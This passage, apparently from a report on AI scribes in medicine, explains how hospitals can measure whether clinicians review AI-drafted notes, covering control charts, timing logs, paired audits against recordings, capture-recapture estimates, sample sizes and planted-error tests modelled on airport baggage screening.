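The unedited share will vary from month to month by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps to separate this ordinary variation from changes that deserve a closer look. It shows each month's figure against the long-run average, with limits three standard deviations ("three sigma") above and below it. If *p* is the average unedited share and *n* is the number of notes in the month, then

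limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Take the Davis average of 14.9% and a doctor who signs 200 notes a month. The standard deviation is √(0.149 × 0.851/200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the limits are about 7.3% and 22.5%. Anywhere from 15 to 44 unedited notes would be ordinary variation, and 45 would be a reason to look. The limits are wider for doctors who sign fewer notes:

| Notes per month | Lower limit | Upper limit |
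|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 38.8% |
| 85 | 3.3% | 26.5% |
| 200 | 7.3% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 18.3% |

The median physician in the Davis pilot produced about 85 notes a month. A part-time doctor who produces 20 could leave a third of them unedited without exceeding the limit.

If nothing has changed, a doctor with 200 notes will still fall outside the limits by chance in about 0.3% of months. That is about one false alarm a year with 31 doctors, and about nine with 250. The real number is probably higher, because the formula treats each note as independent, and a doctor in a hurry may leave a whole evening's notes unedited.

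The chart also needs to compare each doctor with their own average. Habits at Davis differed so much that a chart based on the group average would flag some doctors every month for their usual style. But if a doctor was already skimming when the chart began, skimming will count as normal for them.

Suppose the share of drafts one doctor leaves unedited jumps from 15% to 30% in March. She may have stopped reading the drafts, or she may have seen more patients for routine follow-up. The vendor may also have released a more accurate model or introduced the bullet-point layout she used to create by hand. If many doctors cross the upper limit in the same month, a software update or a fault in the logs is a more likely cause than all of them becoming less attentive at once. A fall below the lower limit is also worth investigating, because the drafts may have got worse.

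The chart doesn't show which of these explanations applies, so crossing a limit proves nothing about the doctor. Someone has to read the notes and preferably compare them with the recordings.

Staying within the limits is even weaker evidence, because a doctor could stop correcting serious errors and still not cross them. Suppose doctors with the Davis averages did this but made all their other edits as before. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, the unedited share could rise by at most 5.3 points, from 14.9% to 20.2%. That is still inside the limits for 200 notes, and random variation would push a doctor over the upper limit in only about one month in four. The actual chance would be lower, because many of those drafts would still get a stylistic edit and so wouldn't count as unedited.

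A control chart of unedited notes can detect a doctor who stops editing, but it may well miss one who still tidies sentences but no longer checks the doses. Separate charts for different parts of the note could help a little. Yazdany's team at the University of California, San Francisco, looks at editing of the history separately from editing of the assessment and plan, where an unchecked treatment decision would appear.

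Comparing clinicians can also identify extreme cases. Cho and colleagues found that 4 of 207 Irvine clinicians had no change in medical terminology in any of their sections. It would be sensible to check those four first, although the method counts terms and would miss a corrected dose.

### What the clock can show

Reading speed is a firmer test, at least for showing that a note was not read. Akhlaghi and colleagues assume that an adult reads 238 words a minute, so a 240-word note takes about a minute. Lee gives five seconds as an example of token review. A clinician could read only about 20 words in five seconds, so one who opens a 240-word note and signs it five seconds later has not read the whole note in that time.

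However, they may have read it earlier. Irvine's clinicians can use their scribe through a phone app or a web page, so a log that covers only one screen could miss the actual review. A health system first needs to know that its log covers every place where a clinician can read the draft. If the log is complete and half of a doctor's notes still show five seconds, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

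A long open time shows much less than a short one about how carefully a doctor reviewed a note. The note may stay open for twenty minutes while the doctor takes a phone call or sees the next patient. Software could exclude periods without scrolling or typing, but it would then miss time the doctor spent reading without scrolling, and it would still count time spent scrolling without reading.

Signing delay mainly indicates how much the clinician is likely to remember. Together with note length, it can also help identify batches of notes signed too quickly to have been read in full. Twenty notes of 240 words take about 20 minutes to read, so a doctor who opens and signs all twenty within ten minutes in the evening can have read only about half the text in that session. A short delay helps with memory, but it is not evidence of careful review, because signing without reading produces the shortest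 delays.

Health systems often treat faster documentation as a success. CHAI suggests two benchmarks: the share of notes closed on the day of the visit should rise by at least 6 percentage points, and documentation time per appointment should fall by about 15%. Skimming the AI drafts would help a clinic reach both benchmarks. CHAI advises organisations to consider these figures alongside note quality and the work involved in reviewing notes.

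The Melbourne study provides an estimate of how much time doctors could save by not reading the drafts. Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated times from typing and reading speeds, assuming that doctors read every word. They did not observe doctors reviewing notes. For average typists, the 248 notes took an estimated 10.3 hours with the scribe and 17.4 hours without it, a saving of 7.1 hours. Reading the drafts accounted for 3.1 of the 10.3 hours. Doctors who skipped the reading but made the same edits would appear to save 10.2 hours, so a manager who looked only at time would see their work as an improvement.

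### When clinicians know what is being counted

Doctors who know about these measures can satisfy them without checking anything, by changing a comma in each note or leaving the draft open on the screen. A compulsory review period, like Capio's in Sweden, guarantees that time passes before a note enters the record, but a doctor can spend that time doing something else.

Some attempts to make unreviewed notes look reviewed would show up in the records. An analyst should be suspicious of a sudden run of notes with only one changed character, or of open times just above a known threshold. Ignoring punctuation would keep a changed comma from counting as an edit, but a swapped synonym would still count.

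Counting only changes to clinical facts would be harder to game, because the doctor would at least have to look at a dose or a symptom to change it. But if doctors had a target for clinical edits, one who found nothing to correct in an accurate draft would still have a reason to change something, and might introduce an error.

The figures can also drift without anyone gaming them. Vendors have good reason to learn from clinicians' edits, and Jeong and colleagues are developing ways to train models on them. As drafts come closer to what clinicians like to read, clinicians should make fewer stylistic edits and the share of drafts left unedited should rise, even if they check the facts as carefully as before. A baseline from the first months after launch may therefore be out of date a year later.

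Clinicians have less reason to manipulate these figures if managers use them only to choose which notes to examine, and not in pay or performance reviews. An unedited note that was open for five seconds and signed in a batch late at night is a good candidate. The examiner should also include some notes that look well reviewed, because a doctor can spend three minutes rewriting the history and still miss a wrong dose in the plan.

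## Auditing signed notes against the recorded visit

To find out whether a clinician missed an error, an auditor has to know what happened at the visit. A paired audit compares the draft note, the signed note and the recording or transcript of the same visit. It takes far more work per note than counting edits, but it can show which errors the clinician corrected and which remained in the signed note.

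### From the recording to a catch rate

A paired audit has six steps:

1. Choose visits at random, and don't tell clinicians which ones. A doctor who expects an audit of a particular note will probably read it more carefully.
2. Keep the recording, the transcript, the untouched draft and the signed note.
3. Have an auditor compare the draft with the recording and list its errors, without seeing what the clinician changed.
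4. Look for each of those errors in the signed note, and record whether the clinician corrected it.
5. Read the signed note for errors that were not in the draft.
6. Grade how serious each error is, ideally without knowing whether the clinician caught it.

For the woman with the cough and the penicillin rash, the audit might produce this list:

| Item | Draft note | Signed note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
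| Penicillin allergy | Missing | Added | Caught |
| Husband's kidney transplant | Listed as hers | Listed as hers | Missed |
| Length of antibiotic course | 5 days, as the doctor said | 7 days | Added by the clinician |
| Chest examination | Missing | "Chest clear" | Auditor cannot check |

The clinician corrected one of the two draft errors that the auditor could check, so the catch rate here is 50%. The wrong course length counts towards the residual error rate but not the catch rate. The auditor cannot check the last line because the doctor never described the examination aloud. This is common. About one in six of the Melbourne emergency doctors' additions contained information that was not in the transcript.

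The Melbourne study also shows that a busy hospital can collect the documents. Each AI-drafted note carried a marker line at the start and end, so Akhlaghi and colleagues could find it in the medical record. They did not look for errors that the doctors had left in.

A transcript is quicker to check than a recording, but it can contain the same mistake as the note. If the speech recognition software drops "null" from "null demyelination", an auditor who has only the transcript will conclude the note is right. Zhou and colleagues, in their study of dictated notes, played each recording repeatedly and at different speeds. When a drug order was partly inaudible, they checked it against the patient's medication list.

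Step 3 takes the most time, but a hospital that skips it and audits only the signed notes can't calculate the catch rate, because those notes don't show which errors clinicians corrected.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Auditors miss errors too, so their list will be incomplete. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two overlapping lists of cases. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries* applies it to deaths reported by two networks of village informants, using the formula

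estimated total = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *M*

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of cases on each list and *M* is the number on both.

Suppose clinicians corrected 40 errors in a sample of drafts, and an auditor who searched the same drafts found 50, including 20 that the clinicians had corrected. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 errors, so the clinicians caught about 40% of them. The clinicians and the auditor together found 70 different errors, which leaves about 30 that nobody found.

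The catch rate can also be calculated directly from the auditor's list, since the clinicians corrected 20 of its 50 errors, or 40%. The formula is mainly useful for estimating how many errors remain in the signed notes. The auditor found 30, but the estimate is 60. Using it also avoids the easy mistake of dividing the clinicians' 40 corrections by the 70 known errors and reporting a catch rate of 57%.

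All this assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the auditor is equally likely to find an error whether or not the clinician corrected it. Step 3 hides the clinician's edits because an auditor who saw them first would know where to look for the corrected errors, which would break this assumption.

Omissions that are hard to spot skew the estimate even when the auditor works blind. If a patient mentions in the middle of a story that she has stopped taking one of her tablets, and the draft leaves it out, the clinician may have forgotten the remark and the auditor may not notice its importance. Both are more likely to catch a false diagnosis at the top of the note. Their two lists of errors then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated catch rate too high.

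Here are the same 40, 50 and 20 errors, separated by type:

| | Clinicians corrected | Auditor found | Both | Estimated total | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 30 | 30 | 18 | 50 | 60% |
| Omissions | 10 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 10% |
| Two estimates added together | 40 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 27% |
| One estimate for all errors | 40 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 40% |

Separating the types lowers the catch rate from 40% to 27%, but the separate estimates are based on very small numbers. If the two searches had found three omissions in common instead of two, the estimated number of omissions would have been 67 instead of 100. The separate estimates would also leave out any omissions that nobody could spot.

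Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, warns that its two sources may have depended on each other, which would make reporting look more complete than it was. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work on why nobody can test the independence assumption directly. The Belgian study says a third source would have helped to check it. A health system could add a second auditor, though both auditors may well overlook the same things.

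Dependence can also make the catch rate look too low. If a draft says "chest clear" and the doctor heard crackles but never mentioned them aloud, the doctor can correct the error but the auditor can't find it. Errors like this reduce the overlap. Hard omissions are probably more common than unspoken findings that the draft gets wrong, so a catch rate from a paired audit is more likely to be too high than too low.

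### How many notes to audit

An audit of a few signed notes will often find nothing, even when errors are fairly common. If a share *r* of signed notes contains a serious error, then

chance of finding no errors in *n* notes = (1 − *r*)^*n*

If 2.5% of signed notes still contain a serious error, an audit of 20 notes has a 60% chance of finding none. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to check 119 notes and find no serious errors.

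| Residual error rate | Chance that 20 notes show no error | Clean notes needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 119 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

A hospital that wants to allow for one error has to plan for 188 notes instead of 119. Both figures assume the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only half would need 239 clean notes to rule out an error rate of 2.5%. Notes by the same doctor tend to have similar problems, so 119 notes from six doctors are weaker evidence about a hospital than 119 notes from 60 doctors.

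Measuring the catch rate takes many more visits, because only drafts with errors count. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, 119 visits will include about six such drafts. If clinicians corrected three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be useful.

Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% would require auditing 2,000 drafts in each period. If each visit takes 20 minutes to audit, that is 667 hours per period, compared with about 40 hours for 119 visits. A large health system might manage this once a year, but it could not do it for each doctor, because a doctor who signs 200 notes a month would have only about ten drafts with serious errors. If the doctor corrected six of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would still run from 31% to 83%.

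Auditors can find errors faster by concentrating on notes that look suspicious, such as those signed within five seconds, but they then have to weight the results to estimate the error rate across all notes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 notes look suspicious. The auditors examine 100 of these and find 10 with serious errors, then examine 100 of the others and find one. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 5.5%, which is too high because suspicious notes make up half of the sample but only 5% of all notes. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%.

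### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues carried out the error-finding step on a large scale in their August 2026 census, *One note in three*. Of the 142 test consultations, 57 were mock UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and put details that scribes tend to get wrong into 30 of them. There were 565 notes in total, including two formats of each note from one product.

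A language model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different developers then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings remained, many of them duplicates. They represent about 265 distinct errors by one grouping.

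At least one finding survived in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. Fox and colleagues do not rank the products, partly because two received audio and the third received a transcript.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. Another 93 involved an invented name or sex. One patient, whose name was inaudible, appeared in the note as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In 32 findings, the note recorded a planned test as already done, such as an ECG that the patient still had to book. Another kind of error did not fit the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and two of the products recorded the splint as applied.

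The share of notes with a finding falls to 24.8% without the invented identities and dates, many of which a patient record might have prevented.

The census covers drafts that no clinician reviewed or signed, so the 31.3% is an estimate of the share of drafts that contain an error. It doesn't show how many of those errors clinicians would catch. Fox and colleagues suggest testing that next by having clinicians review the same notes at a realistic speed.

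### The same notes under four standards

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instructions to the reviewing models. One of the two models reviewed 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

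| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and the same notes, changing the instruction raised the share of failing notes from 28% to 97%. Switching to the other model under the strict instruction roughly doubled the share of failing notes. The lenient review upheld every error the strict panel upheld and added 889 more.

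There is no obvious way to decide which figure is right. Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with 32 of the 33 findings the panel had upheld, but they also considered all 13 of the findings it had rejected to be errors. The panel may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error and asks whether it is real.

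The standard affects some kinds of error much more than others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Omissions raise a similar problem. When Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 reported omissions that the panel had rejected, it attributed ten of the rejections to the information appearing elsewhere in the note. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a penicillin allergy recorded in the history but not in the allergy list is an omission.

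Differences like these make published error rates hard to compare. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier audits, but only 23% in the census. For the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, the shares were 83% and 54%. Fox and colleagues attribute their low figure to their strict panel, which rejected most of the proposed omissions. They found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% from the physicians' self-ratings at UC Davis.

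### Keeping the standard fixed

A hospital that wants to know whether review is getting worse has to measure it the same way each time. If it used the first model in January and the second in July, the share of failing drafts could rise from 28% to 55% even if the scribe hadn't changed.

The standard for what counts as an error also affects the catch rate. Suppose an audit counts 100 serious errors, of which clinicians corrected 60. The next year, a new auditor counts another 100 serious errors, of which clinicians again corrected 60, but also counts 400 minor errors, of which they corrected 40. The catch rate appears to have fallen from 60% to 20%, although clinicians caught just as many serious errors as before. This is a realistic risk, because the physicians who signed dictated notes also removed a larger share of significant errors than of errors in general.

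Written definitions of errors, with examples of borderline cases and a rule for facts that appear in the wrong section, help auditors apply the same standard over time. A hospital can also include some visits from the first audit in every later one, without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors found 40 errors in those visits the first time and 60 the next, their standard has changed or they have become better at finding errors. A similar rise in the new visits is then not evidence that the drafts have become worse. The same check works when the auditor is a language model and its developer replaces it with a new version.

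Human auditors often disagree even when they use the same definitions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, a Dutch study, reports that agreement among auditors of hospital records was 0.25 on whether a patient had suffered an adverse event and 0.40 on whether it was preventable.

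Raw percentages can overstate agreement. The two models in the census agreed on 86.2% of the proposed errors, but because both rejected most of them, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Their agreement on the chance-corrected scale was only 0.44.

Auditors can disagree both about which errors a note contains and about how serious they are. The two annotators of the dictated notes each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, while the two physicians who judged whether errors were clinically significant agreed 85.7% of the time. A second auditor is therefore especially useful for finding errors. Having two people audit every visit would double the work, but having both audit a sample would at least show how much the results depend on the auditor.

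### Why a quality score is not enough

Some evaluations score the whole note instead of counting errors. A common tool is the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which researchers often modify for AI scribes. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* describes a study that used a version with ten qualities, each rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 50. Thirty raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five recorded cases. The human notes scored higher in all five. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes averaged 20.3.

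A score like this can show that a note is disorganised or leaves a lot out, but it is a poor measure of safety. A note with a tenfold overdose could lose four points for accuracy and still score 46 out of 50. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* therefore scores the severity of errors separately. The doctor who graded the notes also listened to the recordings. Otherwise, a fluent false statement might have received full marks.

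Raters don't always agree on quality either. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a scribe vendor's evaluation of 97 visits, the two raters of each note agreed well in general medicine but only moderately on 6 of 11 criteria in cardiology. Fox and colleagues cite an older study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted the other's.

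Quality scores could supplement a paired audit, for instance by detecting when signed notes become longer and harder to use. They can't replace it, because the score of a signed note doesn't show which errors the clinician removed.

### Keeping recordings long enough to audit

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once the clinician has signed the note, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. An audit seems to fit that exception. However, the guidance suggests that clinicians tell patients, "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." A hospital that keeps recordings for an audit would have to change that sentence to avoid misleading patients.

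Keeping recordings also creates work. In England, patients can ask for a copy of any recording or transcript the organisation still holds. The organisation normally has a month to provide it and should pause deletion once the patient has asked. Patients can also object to the storage. If the vendor holds the files, the hospital must tell it clearly how long to keep them. In separate guidance on adopting scribes, NHS England tells buyers to ask how long the product keeps audio, transcripts and outputs for audit.

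A hospital can limit the intrusion by keeping only a small random sample of recordings. The software could select 2% of visits when the recording starts, without showing the clinician which ones, and delete the other recordings as usual once the note is signed. Staff would tell every patient that the hospital may keep the recording for a safety check. The hospital could instead keep every recording for a few weeks and draw the sample later, which would let auditors target suspicious notes but require storing many more private conversations.

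Automatically deleting visit recordings after a fixed number of days could bias the audit. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians who dictated notes took a median of about 23 hours to sign after the text came back, but one note went unsigned for 146 days. If recordings are deleted after two weeks, the audit will exclude the notes that clinicians signed latest, when they probably remembered least about the visit. The countdown to deletion should therefore start when the clinician signs the note.

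Auditors would re-examine old visits to check their own standard, so the recordings would have to stay on file for years. Using simulated visits with actors would avoid keeping real patients' recordings that long.

### Errors that clinicians report themselves

Clinicians' own reports are much easier to collect and don't require keeping recordings. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, typed into their scribe app between June 2024 and October 2025. In that period, 470 physicians used the app for 50,123 visits. They left written comments on only 467 of those visits (0.93%), and 415 of the physicians never left one.

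The researchers removed groups of comments unrelated to safety, which left 390. The largest remaining group, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 37 comments involved words attributed to the wrong person or similar confusions. A group of 67 concerned sleep medicine, but it seems to come largely from one specialist who commented often, so its size doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine.

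These reports count only errors that someone noticed and bothered to report. As Dai and colleagues point out, physicians may correct an error without reporting it. If *e* is the share of drafts with an error, *d* is the catch rate and *w* is the share of caught errors that clinicians report, then

share of visits with a report = *e* × *d* × *w*

Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and clinicians catch 60% of these errors and report a tenth of those they catch. They will report an error in 0.3% of visits. If they start skimming and catch only 30%, the reports fall to 0.15% of visits, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the scribe.

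The San Francisco reports probably cover a small fraction of the errors that doctors saw. At UC Davis, physicians found a problem in 32% of the drafts they rated. The hospitals differ in many ways, but it is very unlikely that drafts in San Francisco were dozens of times better.

Reports are more useful for deciding what auditors should look for. If three doctors report that the scribe confuses the same two drugs, auditors can search recent signed notes for those drugs, check those notes against any remaining recordings, and count how many other doctors missed the error before signing.

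## Testing attention with planted errors

Most of the work in a paired audit goes into finding out what is wrong with the draft. A health system can avoid much of it by planting the errors itself. Suppose it changes a dose in a draft from 5 mg to 50 mg, after checking the original figure against the transcript, and then looks at the signed note. The auditor already knows what is wrong and only has to see whether the clinician corrected it, so

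catch rate = planted errors corrected / planted errors

Each planted error adds one observation, whereas a paired audit must cover about 20 visits to get one if 5% of drafts contain a serious error.

The test measures how often clinicians catch planted errors. This is a good estimate of how often they catch the scribe's own errors only if the two kinds are about equally hard to spot.

### False threats in airport baggage

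Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

The airport system, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button and the software immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

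*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a smuggled item.

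However, screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so their scores on the fakes overstated how well they would detect real threats. Some fakes are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, and 34% looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items in open trays and 8% for items in bags.

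Average scores rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at their job, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. A hospital that kept reusing its planted errors would have the same difficulty interpreting a rising catch rate.

Planted tests can also show when attention drops. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes a four-month field study in which screeners read images for up to an hour at a time. They detected fewer threats as the session went on, but only when they screened many images per minute. A clinic could similarly compare how often doctors catch planted errors early and late in an evening batch of drafts.

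### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It can occur even in a short session, unlike the vigilance decrement, and without an automated system to trust, unlike complacency.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working breast-screening service miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these added, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 planted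 cancers that had been missed in the service.

The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

When targets are rare, people seem to become more reluctant to report them rather than worse at recognising them, as in many of the vigilance experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The shift towards reluctance was larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have exaggerated it.

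Errors in general may not be rare in the drafts a doctor reviews. By the lenient standard that Fox and colleagues tested, 97% of notes had one. Serious errors are much less common, and making frequent small corrections, such as tidying the wording, probably doesn't keep a doctor alert to a serious error such as a wrong dose. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In another experiment, people who often saw one tool became better at finding a rare one, but often seeing water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

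### Whether planting makes reviewers more careful

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more might help them find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68% to 76%. The improvement seems to come from believing that targets are common, not just from feedback.

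The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. Students who searched for both T and O, but saw only planted Ts, became no better at finding an O. If the same is true of notes, planting only wrong doses would not help doctors notice when an allergy is missing.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had less encouraging results with simulated mammograms. They added enough images with known targets to raise the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, volunteers found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe do not recommend a clinical trial. But they compared one reader who saw the extra images against a pair of readers who did not, whereas most clinicians review their notes alone.

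False alarms also do less harm in a note than in cancer screening. A doctor who wrongly suspects an error in a dose can check the transcript in a few seconds, whereas a false alarm on a mammogram may lead to further tests. Making doctors more suspicious of notes in general could therefore be worthwhile, provided they check before they change anything.

Planted errors change a doctor's experience more when the scribe makes few serious errors of its own. Suppose a doctor signs 200 notes a month and the health system plants errors in 3% of the drafts, about the same rate as in Buser and colleagues' airport study. If 0.5% of drafts already contain a serious error, planting raises the number of drafts with serious errors from one to seven a month. If 5% do, the number rises from 10 to 16. Planting is therefore most likely to affect attention when the scribe is more accurate, which is also when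 the prevalence effect should be strongest.

### Three ways to test clinicians

No health system appears to have reported using planted errors to check how clinicians review AI scribe notes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents, and suggest that an organisation could give a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. This is a position paper and contains no results from a working programme.

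The mammogram study is the closest medical precedent. Evans and colleagues gave each planted case a fictitious name and number, added a suitable history, and blocked it from official reporting. Radiologists saw a software notice that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. None of them reported recognising a planted case before that point.

Doing this secretly would be harder with scribe notes. The radiologists were reading images of strangers, but a doctor would immediately notice a draft for a visit that never happened. To keep the test secret, the health system would have to alter the draft of a real visit.

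Planting errors in clinical notes creates a risk that airports don't have when they test screeners with fake guns, because a planted wrong dose that a doctor misses could remain in a real patient's record. Errors in signed notes spread, as Klang (2026) also points out, so correcting the original might not remove every copy.

A health system could choose between three designs:

| | Simulated visit | Copy of a past note | Live draft with a block |
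|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinician reviews | Draft of a visit with an actor | Old draft in a separate test system | Altered draft of a real visit |
| Memory of the visit | Fresh | Faded, or none | As in normal work |
| Does the clinician know this note is a test? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main cost | Actors' and clinicians' time | Clinicians' reading time | Building and checking the block |
| Risk to patients | None | None if the copy stays out of the record | A planted error could escape |

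Simulated visits are the safest design that still lets clinicians use their own memory of the conversation. If a visit and its review take 20 minutes, 100 tests with one planted error each will need about 33 hours of clinicians' time, as well as the actors' time. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. The result therefore measures their ability to catch errors, and they may catch far fewer on a busy afternoon.

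Planting errors in copies of past notes is easier, but it tests a different skill. A doctor can't be expected to remember what a patient said about allergies eight months ago, and a colleague who wasn't at the visit never heard it. Either of them would need the transcript to find the error, so the test would measure how well they compare two documents. It could still help check whether a new screen layout makes errors easier to see.

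Only errors planted in live drafts test how clinicians ordinarily review notes. Suppose the scribe has correctly drafted "penicillin allergy" for the woman with the cough. The software saves the original and changes the line to "no known drug allergies". When her doctor clicks to sign, the software holds the note, shows the doctor the planted change, and releases the note only after the doctor confirms the correct version.

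The block should not rely on searching for the planted words, because a search would miss the error if the doctor shortened the line to "NKDA", a common abbreviation for the same statement. The software also has to keep the altered draft from being used for prescriptions, billing codes or the patient's summary, and hide it from colleagues who can open unsigned notes. Even then, the doctor might remember the false line and act on it before signing.

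Suppose a health system plants errors in 100 of 10,000 drafts, clinicians miss 40 of them, and the block fails for one in 200 of those missed. On average, 0.2 planted errors would enter the record. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error made by the scribe itself, and clinicians catch 60% of those errors, 200 would enter the record. The planted errors add little risk by comparison, but the health system would have created that risk deliberately, which would be very hard to defend to a patient who was harmed.

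I think a hospital should start with simulated visits and keep dangerous errors, such as false allergies, out of live drafts until it has thoroughly tested the block that keeps planted errors out of signed notes. The drawback is that clinicians' catching a wrong date or occupation may be weak evidence that they would catch a wrong dose.

### Memory, recognition and consent

In a test, the delay between the visit and the review has to match normal work. If clinicians usually review notes in the evening, a simulated visit with immediate review will make the catch rate look too high. Healthcare Dive relays advice to set timetables so that clinicians review notes while the visit is fresh in their minds. Planted errors could test this advice by showing whether clinicians catch fewer of them after a longer delay.

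Clinicians may come to recognise planted errors, as screeners recognise some fake threats. An error written by a person might not match the AI scribe's style, and staff may warn each other about a memorable one. Planting copies of errors that auditors have found in real drafts should help. An omission leaves no odd wording, but the missing detail has to be one the clinician would normally want in the note, or leaving it out would be a reasonable choice.

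Planted errors with realistic wording may still be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a test plan by Monichetti and Snyder for comparing airport screeners' performance on fictional and real threats. A hospital could similarly run a paired audit, comparing catch rates for planted errors and the scribe's own over the same months, separately for omissions and false statements. If clinicians caught 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the scribe's own, the planted ones would be too easy.

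The hospital can tell clinicians about the programme without saying which notes it will alter. The airport's screeners knew about the fake images, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the extra images because they thought deceiving professional radiologists in a clinic would be impossible. Knowing about the programme may make clinicians more careful, which is welcome if the programme is permanent. But a single announced month of testing would probably overstate the normal catch rate.

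Live tests also concern patients, because they put a false statement in a patient's draft note, if only briefly. I think hospitals should tell patients about the tests and let them opt out.

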